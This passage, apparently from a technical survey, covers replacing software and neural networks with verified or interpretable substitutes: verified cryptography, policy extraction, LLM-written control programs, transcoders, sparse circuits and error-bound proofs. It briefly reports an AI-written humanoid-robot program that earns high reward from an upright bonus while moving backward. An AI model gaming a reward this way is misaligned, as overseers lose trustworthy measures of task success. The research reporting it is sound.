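The widely used Curve25519 does arithmetic modulo the prime 2^255 − 19, so its code reduces a product by multiplying the part above the lowest 255 bits by 19 and adding the result to the rest. These numbers are too long for one machine word, so the code has to carry between several words. It may mishandle a carry that occurs for only a tiny fraction of inputs. Random tests would almost certainly miss such a bug, but an attacker might find it.

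Fast code can also look nothing like the standard it implements. The encryption scheme ML-KEM needs batches of 256 numbers below 3,329. Its standard includes a procedure that reads random data 12 bits at a time, giving numbers from 0 to 4,095, and discards any that are too big. PQShield's *Formally verifying AVX2 rejection sampling for ML-KEM* describes an assembly version that checks 32 candidates at once and uses a table to group the valid ones together. Researchers proved it correct by splitting the program into pieces simple enough for automatic solvers. The ML-KEM implementation that contains it is as fast as unverified code for the same processors and has a separate proof that it protects against timing attacks.

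Microsoft is adding verified components to SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows and Azure. Amazon's engineers had to write in a language built for proof, while Microsoft's write ordinary Rust. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* (2026) explains how they connect it to the standard:

1. People and AI agents write the standard in Lean, loop for loop, so that a cryptographer can compare the two side by side. They also run the Lean version on the official test data.
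2. A tool called Aeneas translates the Rust code into Lean. Rust's ownership rules ensure that nothing else can change an array while a function is using it, so Aeneas can treat a function that modifies an array as one that returns a new array.
3. Agents write a proof that the translated code refines the standard, and Lean checks it.

The proofs for ML-KEM and the hash function SHA-3 are complete and cover the separate versions of the code for different processors. That code is already in test versions of Windows. The trusted base includes the compiler, Aeneas, and hand-written models of some special processor instructions.

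AI did less of the work in a similar project on cryptographic code for the Ethereum blockchain. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) reports that AI provers handled case distinctions and simple arithmetic, while people still had to find loop invariants and choose the mathematical definitions. This finding is based on very few theorems, two of which an AI prover completed in February 2026.

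### The Lean version of zlib

The AI-written version of zlib is the most ambitious attempt so far to have AI carry out a whole replacement. Claude first wrote a readable version of the compression format in Lean, then ran zlib's existing tests on it, and then proved theorems about it. De Moura describes a fourth step, a faster version with a proof that it matches the readable one, as unfinished in February 2026. The main theorem at that point was:

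for all data smaller than 1 GiB and every compression level, decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

The size limit comes from Claude's proof, not from the format. The proof used a counter to bound the number of steps, and a gigabyte was enough to make it work. In a more useful version, shown in Lean's slides from June 2026, the caller sets a maximum output size and the theorem covers all data up to that size. Such a maximum also protects against small malicious files that expand until they fill the computer's memory.

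The theorem would still be true if "compress" and "decompress" both returned their input unchanged, or if both used the same wrong code table. In the second case, the program could neither read other programs' files nor write files they could read. The existing tests make such errors unlikely for ordinary files but can't rule them out. The theorem also covers only data compressed by the library itself, so it doesn't guarantee that the decompressor correctly handles files that are damaged, malicious or produced by other compressors.

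A specification of the format would fill most of these gaps. Senjak (2018) wrote one in Coq for Deflate, the compression method zlib uses, along with a decompressor proved to follow it. The published standard is in English, so nobody could prove that the Coq version matched it, and Senjak tested the match on a standard collection of files instead.

Speed may be a bigger obstacle to replacing the original. Langley wrote a decompressor in Lean for the newer format Zstandard, and the finished program is ten times slower than the standard tool. Zstandard's published description gives three sample tables for testing, while language models took about 20 minutes to prove that every table his program builds has the right size and that each entry leads to a valid next one. They had to rewrite some of his code to make the proof easier.

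Since version 151, Firefox has instead used zlib-rs, a Rust rewrite that has no theorem like the one above. Trifecta Tech's *zlib-rs* reports that the rewrite matches the speed of the C libraries.

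## Replacing a whole network with a readable program

Engineers can also replace a neural network with an ordinary program and prove properties of the program instead. The network supplies answers for training, much as Amazon's old authorization engine supplied answers for the new one. It can label as many inputs as needed, and a learning algorithm can fit a simpler program to those labels. Once the program is in use, the network doesn't need a proof, and the two can disagree as long as the program performs its task adequately.

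Most of this work concerns policies. A policy takes in the current state of a game or machine and returns an action.

### VIPER

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) replaced neural policies with decision trees. A decision tree is a series of comparisons, such as "is the ball's speed above 2?", in which each answer leads to another comparison or to an action. Trees suit automatic solvers because every path through a tree is a short list of inequalities.

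The obvious way to build the tree is to record the network playing and fit a tree to the recordings. But the tree will sometimes make a small mistake and reach a state that the network never visits, where it has no example to follow. An older algorithm, DAGGER, solves this by letting the tree play and asking the network what it would have done. VIPER, the new algorithm, also concentrates on the states where mistakes are expensive:

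1. Run the network and record each state with the action the network chose.
2. Give each recorded state a weight according to how much a wrong action there could cost.
3. Sample the records in proportion to their weights, and fit a tree to the sample.
4. Run the new tree, record the states it reaches, and label them with the network's choices.
5. Add these to the records and go back to step 2. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the best tree.

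The weights come from Q(s, a), an estimate of the total reward that will follow if the policy takes action a in state s:

weight of s = Q(s, the network's action) − Q(s, the worst action)

Suppose the task is to balance a pole. When the pole is upright, the best push might be worth 100 and the worst 98, so the weight is 2. When the pole is about to fall, the values might be 100 and 5, so the weight is 95, and step 3 picks this state about 48 times as often as the upright one.

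Bastani and colleagues use a small example to show why agreement with the network is a poor measure of quality. In a slightly simplified version, a walker starts in the middle of a corridor. The best prize is behind a door near the left end, a slightly smaller prize is at the right end, and the left end is empty. The best policy is to walk left and go through the door. A policy that always walks left agrees with it everywhere except at the door but earns nothing, while one that always walks right earns nearly as much as the best policy despite disagreeing with it almost everywhere.

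| Task | Size of tree | Reward of tree | Reward of network | What the researchers proved about the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari *Pong* | 769 nodes | 21.0 | 21.0 | How far five states can shift without changing the action |
| Toy version of *Pong* | 31 nodes | 250 | 250 | It never loses (after a repair) |
| Cart-pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) | 3 nodes | 200 | 200 | The pole stays up for ten steps, in a simplified model |
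| Half-cheetah (a simulated running robot) | 9,757 nodes | 4,014 | 4,189 | Nothing reported |

In the toy game, a paddle keeps a ball from hitting the floor. The 31-node tree played perfectly in tests, but the solver Z3 found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moves back and forth and can miss the ball. The researchers added one comparison at the top of the tree to pick a safer action in that situation, and Z3 then proved that the tree never loses.

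That proof covers games of any length because it uses an invariant. The screen is 20 units high and the ball moves at least one unit up or down per step, so a ball that starts in the upper half returns there within 40 steps unless the paddle misses it. If the tree never misses the ball during those 40 steps from any such start, it never misses at all. Each check took less than five seconds.

The other proofs are weaker. The cart-pole proof covers only ten steps and uses a linear approximation of the laws of motion. Bastani and colleagues also wanted to prove that the cart and pole settle to rest, but neither the tree nor the network did this, since they were rewarded only for keeping the pole up. They had to fit another tree to a conventional controller instead. For Atari *Pong* they had no mathematical model of the game, so they could only measure robustness, which took under three seconds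 per state. Reluplex, working on a network with the same seven inputs, took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the states and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

A person can read a tree with 3 nodes, or with patience one with 31, but not one with 9,757. Some of that size may be avoidable. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees, though much smaller than DAGGER's, do not perform as well as trees of their size can.

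### A program that drives a racing car

A program that can do arithmetic may need far fewer branches than a tree. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018), people write a sketch, a template that fixes the general form of the program and leaves gaps for a search to fill. The search tries programs similar to the current one and keeps whichever gives answers closest to the network's. It also adds the states the program itself reaches to those used for the comparison, as DAGGER does.

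They tested the method on TORCS, a car-racing simulator. Their sketch called for a program that switches between PID controllers, a standard kind of controller that responds to the current error, its recent total and how fast it is changing. This is the program that the search found for acceleration, in simpler notation:

```
if the car is within 0.001 of the centre line then target := 0.44
else target := 0.40
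acceleration := 3.97 × (target − rpm)
              + 0.01 × (sum of the last five values of target − rpm)
              + 48.79 × (previous rpm − rpm)
```

It uses only two of the 29 sensors, the car's position and its engine speed (rpm).

The program was slower than the network. On the easier of two tracks, its laps took 61.6 seconds, compared with 54.3 for the network, and its reward was 3% lower. On the harder track, its laps took 2 minutes 39 seconds, compared with 1 minute 50, and its reward was 23% lower. But on four tracks that neither had driven before, the program always finished while the network crashed every time, perhaps partly because a slower car is easier to keep on an unfamiliar road.

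The proofs about this program are not very useful. One shows that the acceleration command always lies between −54.53 and 53.03, but the simulator already cuts off extreme commands. Another shows that the command can change only so sharply when the engine speed is nearly steady. Neither shows that the car stays on the track, which would require a model of the car and the road.

The network was still important to the search. Without it, the best program took 2 minutes 7 seconds to lap the easier track, and twelve hours of searching found no program that could finish the harder one.

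### Reading a program out of the weights

VIPER and the search by Verma and colleagues use only the network's outputs, whereas MIPS, from *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024), examines its internal states. MIPS works on small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and carry a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next.

1. Train networks of different sizes to find a very small one that gets every test right.
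2. Rewrite its weights in a simpler form that computes the same thing.
3. Group the hidden states into clusters, and label each cluster with bits or whole numbers.
4. Tabulate how the labels change with each input, and search for a short formula that reproduces the table.

For a network that adds two binary numbers s and t, the hidden states form four clusters, one for each combination of two bits. One bit is the digit to output and the other is the carry. MIPS turned this into a Python program that repeats two lines for each pair of digits:

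```
digit := carry xor s xor t
carry := 1 if carry + s + t > 1, else 0
```

The program adds numbers using the method children learn at school, but in base 2. Michaud and colleagues proved by hand in Dafny that it correctly adds any two binary numbers, including ones outside the test set.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 such tasks. For some of the others, noise in the hidden states put a few wrong numbers in the table, and the search found no formula to fit them. In other cases the hidden states did not form clusters. A network that finds the most common number in a list, for example, can track a quantity that varies continuously. The 52% success rate overstates how well the method works, because the researchers had already discarded every task that the network failed to learn perfectly.

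More recent work extends the idea to transformers, but only to ones built for the purpose. *Weights to Code* (2026) reports programs of 22 to 31 lines for three simple tasks, extracted from a single-layer "Discrete Transformer". The method can't be applied directly to a network already in use, because it requires training this special network first.

### Programs written by language models

A language model can write a policy from a description of the task, test it in a simulator and revise it, without a network to imitate. Comparisons with a trained network therefore measure how well each performs the task, not how often they agree.

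In *Program Distillation*, Zheng, Ren and He (2026) had ten language models write programs for 27 control tasks, from *Blackjack* to simulated walking robots. Their rules banned stored weights and tables of prepared answers, so a model couldn't hide a network inside its program. They compared the programs with networks trained by PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, scoring both from 0 to 1.

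| Policy | 11 tasks with a fixed set of actions | 16 tasks with continuous actions | All 27 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting programs | – | – | 0.204 |
| Networks trained by PPO | 0.733 | 0.603 | 0.656 |
| Programs by Claude Opus 5 (best of ten models) | 0.864 | 0.633 | 0.728 |
| Programs by Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (worst of ten) | 0.588 | 0.343 | 0.443 |

Five of the ten language models beat PPO. But the networks had only one training run of at most a million steps per task, and longer training can change the result. *Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written programs with PPO on six Atari games. The programs did better than PPO on all six when PPO had 100,000 steps of training, but on only three when it had 20 million.

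The programs can be much smaller than the networks. Zheng and colleagues' networks have two hidden layers of 64 units, with 4,096 weights between those layers alone. Ahmed and colleagues' *Pong* program mainly aims the paddle at where the ball will be in five steps, and holds still if it is already within four pixels. An earlier version aimed at the ball's current position and lost by 8 points, while the revised version won by 18. The program took 11 millionths of a second to choose an action, compared with 77 for the network.

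Programs do worse when the policy has to set the force at every joint of a robot. In *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026) found that programs written by Gemini 3 Pro matched or beat the best of several trained networks in 15 of 19 environments, though the ties include two mazes that neither method could solve. The programs did well at moving a robot's hand, where an action is a direction and a distance, but fell behind on a group of tasks where they had to set the force at each joint. The small lead that Zheng and colleagues found for programs on continuous tasks doesn't contradict this, because they trained their networks less thoroughly.

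A program can also get a high reward while failing at its task. One of Ahmed and colleagues' programs for a humanoid robot scored 473, higher than three of the four methods they compared it with. Most of that score came from a bonus for staying upright, and the robot typically ended up 44 centimetres behind where it started.

An AI-written program still needs a good specification. In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 174 programs for rolling hot steel slabs to a target thickness. Z3 proved key safety properties of every program, and a complete audit of one typically took a twentieth of a second. The best program stalled under unfamiliar conditions, which the specification allowed because it didn't require the slab to get thinner. It also exceeded the equipment's force or torque limits 13 times in 81 simulated cases,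 compared with 4 times for a simple hand-written program. The proofs covered the program's commands but not the forces they produced.

### Replacement within a tolerance

None of these programs comes with a proof that it behaves like the network it replaces. Attala (2023), in *Verification of RoboChart Models with Neural Network Components*, proved a result of that kind for a replacement in the opposite direction. He replaced the PID controller in a model of a two-wheeled Segway robot with a neural network, and set out to prove that the new system's outputs never differ from the old one's by more than a constant ε. The proof combines Isabelle with Marabou, a verifier for neural networks. The method works only for components that run in a repeating cycle and keep no memory between cycles.

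Attala's relation is refinement with a tolerance of ε on the output values. Exact refinement preserves every property of the old component's individual behaviours, while the tolerant version preserves only those that the old component satisfies by a large enough margin. If the old controller never sets the motor above 90% of its power and ε is 5 percentage points, the new one never sets it above 95%. This guarantees that the new controller respects a limit of 100%, but not a limit of 92%.

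Thresholds are a problem even when ε is tiny. Suppose the motor ignores commands below 10. If the old controller sends 10.1 and the new one sends 9.9, the robot moves under the old controller but not under the new one. A tolerance is no help for a component whose only outputs are "brake" and "don't brake", because two such outputs can't differ by a small amount.

The tolerances also add up. If B stays within ε₁ of A and C stays within ε₂ of B, C is only certain to stay within ε₁ + ε₂ of A. In a moving robot, each small difference also changes the next sensor reading. Suppose the old controller multiplies any small disturbance by at most a at each step, and a difference of ε in the command moves the robot by at most ε. After t steps, the paths of the two robots differ by at most

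ε × (1 + a + a² + … + a^(t−1))

If a is 0.5, disturbances shrink over time and the total stays below 2ε however long the robot runs. If a is 1.1, the bound after 50 steps is about 1,164ε, which is probably useless. A bound on the controller is therefore little help in predicting the robot's path unless somebody has also shown that the original system is stable.

An engineer replacing a network with a program could try to prove the same kind of bound. The verifier would have to handle the network over its whole range of inputs, which today is possible only for small networks. The bound is also often unnecessary. Bastani and colleagues proved directly that their tree never loses, so it didn't matter how closely the tree followed the network. The bound becomes important when nobody can write down the goal and the network's behaviour is the only standard.

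### Tasks that may have no short program

The policies that were successfully replaced, for *Pong*, cart-pole and the racing car, take between 4 and 29 numbers as input. Their behaviour follows a compact rule, such as moving the paddle to where the ball will land. Their goals are also easy to state, so a search can score candidates and a solver can be given a property to prove. Half-cheetah has a clear goal too, but VIPER needed almost ten thousand nodes to imitate the half-cheetah network, which suggests that the behaviour is harder to express as a tree.

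A network's size is poor evidence for one objection to going further, which is that tasks that need large networks have no short program. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, studied a network for the game *Breakout* with room for 20,486 weights. OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra had written the weights directly, without training, and only 815 were nonzero. Two AI agents independently translated the network into Python, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

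Trained networks may be harder to translate than Astra's. Astra planned a strategy and then encoded it in the weights, so there was a program to recover. Most networks get nearly all their weights from training, which seldom gives individual units such a clear purpose.

Goworek and colleagues also asked Astra to write weights for networks that recognise handwritten digits, a task with no obvious rule. These networks were right about 50% of the time, compared with 97% for a trained network of the same design. A simple program that compares each image with the average image of each digit scored 82%. That program has only a few lines of code, but it also needs ten average images of 784 pixels each, or 7,840 numbers taken from data. The trained network contains about 26,500 numbers. A fair measure of a program's length has to include these numbers, because otherwise any network would count as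 a short program that loads a large file.

The experiment is only indirect evidence that no short program exists. Astra had to produce weights in a single reply, without seeing the images or running any code. A program written without those restrictions might do much better.

No program of a few pages could replace a whole language model, because language models have learned a great many facts that don't follow from one another. A program that can correctly answer a million unrelated yes-or-no questions needs about a million bits of information, or 125 kilobytes, however cleverly someone writes it.

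Even when no short program can do a whole task, one may be able to do part of it. VIPER's decision tree for *Pong* takes as input the positions and movements of the ball and paddle, which other software has extracted from the image. Ahmed and colleagues' Atari programs likewise depend on a separate tool that turns each frame into a list of objects. In a car, recognising a pedestrian may take a network with millions of weights, but one line of arithmetic on distance and speed is enough to decide whether to brake.

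An engineer can write and verify that line, but as with a shield, the car's safety still depends on the detector that measures the distance. A network trained to go straight from camera images to steering and braking may not calculate a distance anywhere. The engineer would then have to train a separate detector to supply the distance to the program.

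## Replacing parts inside a large network

If nobody can write a program that does a network's whole job, engineers could try replacing the network one part at a time, as they do with legacy software. Each substitute would be easier to understand or verify than the part it replaced.

People make three claims for such substitutes. The first is that a substitute explains how the network produced an answer, which researchers can test by changing something inside the network and checking that the answer changes as the explanation implies. The second is that it predicts what the network will do, which they have to test on inputs not used to build it. The third is that it can run in the network's place with a proof, which requires a limit on its error for every input the system can receive. Most researchers so far have aimed at explanation.

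### Parts without separate jobs

A transformer is a stack of layers, each with two main parts. Attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. The MLP (multilayer perceptron), a simple network of units like those described earlier, then processes each token separately. Each token has a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, and both parts read from it and add their results to it.

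Attention layers, MLPs and single units (neurons) all have clear inputs and outputs, so they look like natural parts to swap. But they rarely have one job each. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain that a neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. One likely reason is superposition: a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over several of them. Suppose two neurons have to represent three concepts:

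| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1 | 0 |
| Bridges | 0 | 1 |
| Tuesdays | 0.7 | 0.7 |

A later unit can detect Tuesdays by computing max(0, neuron 1 + neuron 2 − 1), which is 0.4 for Tuesdays and 0 for cats or bridges alone. It gives a false alarm for a text about cats on bridges, but such texts are rare. Replacing neuron 1 with a perfect cat detector would stop the network from detecting Tuesdays.

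Attention layers have the same problem. Each has several heads that work in parallel, and Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that the computations they could identify in a small language model typically spanned more than one head.

### Layers that compensate

Removing a part and measuring the damage is also a poor way to learn what the part does, because other parts may compensate. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested this on a language model with 7 billion weights. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and replaced one attention layer's output with that layer's output on a different prompt. They then measured how much each remaining layer contributed to the score of the original answer.

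When researchers disabled an important attention layer, a later one often contributed more, and some late MLPs that normally lower the leading answer's score lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the network, these two reactions restored about 70% of the lost score. For example, if disabling a layer directly removes 10 points, the final score falls by only about 3, so an engineer who looks only at the final score will underestimate the layer's importance. The model compensated this way even though it was trained without dropout, the random switching-off of units that researchers had suspected was the cause.

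Layers also interfere with one another in an intact network. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the directions in which layers change the residual stream, on a scale from 1 (same) to −1 (opposite). In five of seven families of open models, neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, so each layer partly undid what the previous one had added. When the researchers altered the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction.

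A layer's output often contains errors that the next layer has learned to correct. This is like an extreme case of Hyrum's law, in which every component relies on its neighbour's accidental behaviour. The next layer might also correct some of a substitute's mistakes, but this is not guaranteed. GPT-2, a common test model, did not show this pattern, so parts that can be replaced there may be harder to replace in newer models.

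### Transcoders

Researchers can instead train a substitute whose parts are easier to interpret. A transcoder replaces an MLP with a much wider layer of units, called features, only a few of which are active at once. Building one takes four steps:

1. Run the original model on a large amount of text, recording what enters and leaves the MLP.
2. Train the transcoder to turn the same inputs into the same outputs, while penalising it for using many features at once.
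3. Put the transcoder in the MLP's place.
4. Run the modified model and measure how far its predictions differ from the original's.

Training minimises

(size of the error)² + λ × (penalty for active features)

A larger λ leaves fewer active features for a person to read but increases the approximation error.

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. A single feature can so replace a chain of similar features that pass the same information up through the layers. Their largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, and the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million. Only around a hundred are active for each token.

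They replaced every MLP in the 18-layer model and left attention alone. On a varied set of prompts, the new model's most likely next token matched the original's 50% of the time. The prompts excluded tokens that the original model got wrong and those it predicted with at least 80% confidence, so the figure describes moderately hard predictions.

Some of the mismatch arises because the transcoder is trained on inputs recorded in the original model, but once it is running, its own earlier errors distort the inputs it receives. A decision tree trained only on recordings of a network makes mistakes for the same reason.

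### Error terms

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct these errors. They run the original model, record the difference between each MLP's output and its transcoder's, and add it back as a constant. If the MLP outputs 3.0 and the transcoder 2.6, the error term is 0.4. They also hold the attention patterns and some scaling factors at their values from the original run. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as the original.

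It does so only for that prompt because, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out, the error terms are specific to the input. Getting the error terms for a new prompt requires running the original network, so the corrected model can help explain an answer the network has already given but can't replace the network.

The explanation is a graph that traces influence from the prompt through the active features to the output. The original model completes the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" as "NDAG", and the graph for this prompt shows separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path leads to features that promote that word's first letter in the right position.

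Error terms appear in the graph as nodes with no inputs, because nothing explains them. The replacement score, one measure of quality, is the share of influence from prompt to output that avoids these nodes. In a representative example, the score was 0.61 with the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with a separate transcoder for each layer. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports that letting layers share a budget of active features raised the average score by another 0.04.

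Some graphs explain very little. When someone disguised a request for malware with scrambled capitals and spelling, almost every node on that text was an error term. Fixing the attention patterns can also hide the interesting part of the computation. One model was asked to choose the year the Second World War ended and answered "B". The graph traced this answer to the "B" next to 1945 but didn't show how the model picked that option.

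Even a complete graph may describe a different mechanism from the one the network uses, because cross-layer features can skip steps. To check for this, Ameisen and colleagues changed features in the corrected model, made the corresponding changes in the original, and compared the effects. The effects were fairly similar one layer later but differed more with each subsequent layer. The graphs are therefore best treated as hypotheses to test by experiment.

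### Replacements without error terms

A substitute that runs on new inputs has to work without error terms. Results so far vary greatly with the task. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a transcoder-based replacement for a model with 600 million weights chose the same next token as the original 98.7% of the time. That test used a small set of prompts about a few narrow tasks. For varied text, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, still gives about 50%.

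*DifFRACT* (2026) describes replacing all 32 MLPs in the image generator FLUX.1 [schnell]. In a visual comparison of images from ten prompts, the modified model kept the overall composition and the positions of objects but changed textures, small objects and sharp edges. These changes may be acceptable in an illustration, but changes to small objects could matter in a system that has to detect distant pedestrians. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that an image classifier's accuracy stayed close to the original when transcoders replaced only late layers and fell when they replaced all layers.

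A different approach simplifies the weights. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate each matrix (table) of weights by the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros, so each unit between the two has only a few connections for a person to follow. They replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small, the smallest version of GPT-2, leaving about 27 million nonzero weights.

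The individual errors accumulated, and the new model's loss was 3.90. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and a loss of 3.90 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of e^(−3.90), or about 2.0%. The researchers then retrained the nonzero weights together on 16 million tokens, which reduced the loss to 3.44 and raised the typical probability to 3.2%.

This retraining rewarded the model for predicting text, not for matching GPT-2. It produced a useful sparse model but weaker evidence that each new matrix does what the old one did.

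Bushnaq and colleagues avoid an initial approximation error by splitting the original weights into pieces that, together with a remainder, add up to exactly those weights. They train the pieces so that only a few matter for any given input. To test this, they search for the combination of supposedly irrelevant pieces whose removal does the most damage. This adversarial search is harder to pass than random removal, but it isn't a proof. The model they split has 67 million weights and four layers. In a separate comparison on one GPT-2 matrix, Yan and colleagues couldn't get the original version of the method to match the accuracy of the alternatives.

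### Networks trained with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained sparse transformers on Python code by setting all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

They then looked for circuits, small groups of parts that can perform a task by themselves. For each of 20 simple tasks, they removed as many parts as possible, fixing each removed part's output at its average value. The circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. When they removed only a task's circuit, performance on that task fell severely.

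One circuit determines whether a piece of text in a program should end with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and a second neuron is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text. The complete circuit has nine connections.

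Another circuit determines whether a list should end with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. Two open brackets in 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, while one gives 0.05. But two in 50 tokens give only 0.04, so the model should fail on a long nested list by closing it with one bracket, as if it were a short flat one.

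When Gao and colleagues tried longer lists, the full model started leaving out the second bracket, as predicted. Longer lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. This is some of the best evidence that people who understand a circuit can predict a failure on inputs nobody has tried, though the researchers chose the task for its simplicity.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match the strongest models. The researchers also had trouble keeping sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

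### Bridges to an ordinary model

To apply the method to an existing network, Gao and colleagues train a sparse model alongside it and connect the two with "bridges" before each attention layer and each MLP. One half of each bridge translates the existing network's activations into the sparse model's, and the other half translates them back.

Training rewards accurate translation between the two models. It also uses hybrids, which start a computation in one model and pass it across a bridge to finish in the other, and rewards the sparse model when a hybrid's predictions match the ordinary model's. This is stricter than requiring only matching final answers, because the two models have to correspond at every stage.

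The researchers tested the bridges on an ordinary four-layer model. They gave the sparse model and the ordinary model text that opened with a double quotation mark, changed the sparse model's "quote type" signal to its value for a single mark, and used a bridge to transfer the change to the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to close the text with a single mark. In a second test, they changed a signal that indicates whether a line of code should end with a colon. The ordinary model's prediction again moved in the right direction, but less sharply.

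Two successful edits suggest that these signals mean roughly the same thing in both models, but they don't show that the whole sparse model can replace the ordinary one. Gao and colleagues propose training bridged models for narrow but important behaviours, such as deception or refusing requests. This would take less computation than copying a whole model.

### How errors grow from layer to layer

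Suppose an engineer has replaced every layer of a network and knows the largest error each substitute can make. These errors can grow from layer to layer, much as they grew from step to step for the robot with a replaced controller, but now each layer has its own limits. Call the original layers f₁, f₂ and so on, and their substitutes g₁, g₂ and so on. Two numbers describe each layer:

- εᵢ is the most that gᵢ's output can differ from fᵢ's when both receive the same input.
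- Lᵢ is the amplification factor, the most by which fᵢ can magnify a difference between two inputs.

Let eᵢ be the largest possible difference between the two networks after layer i. The difference that enters the layer, at most eᵢ₋₁, can grow by a factor of Lᵢ, and the substitute then adds an error of its own:

eᵢ ≤ Lᵢ × eᵢ₋₁ + εᵢ

Both networks start with the same input, so e₀ = 0. For three layers, repeating the rule gives

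e₃ ≤ ε₁ × L₂ × L₃ + ε₂ × L₃ + ε₃

In general, each layer's error is multiplied by the amplification factors of all later layers:

total error ≤ Σ εᵢ × (Lᵢ₊₁ × Lᵢ₊₂ × … × Lₙ)

With 12 layers and an error of 0.01 in each, an amplification factor of 1 gives a total of 0.12. A factor of 1.5 gives

0.01 × (1 + 1.5 + 1.5² + … + 1.5¹¹) ≈ 2.6

The first layer accounts for about a third of this, because its error passes through the eleven layers after it. That fits the finding that replacing only the late layers of an image classifier is easier than replacing all of its layers.

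A factor above 1 is quite possible in a transformer. Each layer adds its result to the residual stream, so a difference already in the stream remains, and the layer can add to it. If the added part can change by up to half as much as the input, the factor can be as high as 1.5.

An error of 0.01 is also optimistic. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports substitutes for attention layers and MLPs whose average errors are below 0.3 times the average size of the original outputs. These errors are averaged over a sample, but the bound requires the largest error on any input that could reach the layer, including inputs distorted by earlier substitutes.

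The actual error is usually much smaller than the bound. Twelve unrelated errors of 0.01 mostly point in different directions, so without amplification they add up to about √12 × 0.01, or 0.035. Later layers may also correct some of them. But a proof can't rely on either effect without showing that it holds for every input.

In some systems the factor can never exceed 1. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in stages, can use a separate network for each range of noise levels. *Noise-Level Adjacency in Diffusion Training* (2026) proves that replacing several of these networks causes a total change no larger than the sum of the changes at each stage. Change here means how much the probability of any possible result can shift, and later stages can't magnify such a shift. If ten replacements each shift probabilities by at most 0.01, the probability of any particular kind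 of image shifts by at most 0.1.

Exact refinement adds no error, because every εᵢ is zero. CompCert can therefore chain 14 translations without accumulating error, while each approximate part in a network uses up some of the error the whole system can tolerate.

### Shorter proofs from understanding

If researchers understand how a network works, they may be able to prove something about the whole network without bounding every layer separately. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on a very small task in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 one-layer transformers without MLPs to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. On average, the models were right 99.92% of the time.

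A computer can prove a model's exact accuracy by running it on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs. This takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations, but it shows nothing about how the model works.

Gross and colleagues found that the models attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. When a number increases by 1, its weight in the attention calculation is multiplied by about 3.4. If the input is 48, 50, 48, 48, the 50 has nearly 12 times the weight of each 48 and receives about 80% of the attention.

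This structure allows a shorter proof. Attention produces a weighted average, and an average can't be worse than the worst thing in it. If the model is right when the remaining numbers are all 20 and when they are all 35, it is also right when they are a mixture of 20s and 35s. The proof therefore only has to check cases described by three numbers: the largest, the last and one other. If any case related to an input fails, the proof counts that input as wrong, so the accuracy it establishes is lower than the true accuracy.

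Proofs that use still more of the explanation only have to check pairs of numbers:

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check cases of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check cases of two numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder bounds | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The last proof is weak because it combines worst cases that can't occur together, much as interval bounds do in a neural-network verifier.

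Proofs of similar length gave tighter bounds for models that fitted the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations, since a good explanation should make the proof shorter, the bound tighter, or both.

### Noise without a pattern

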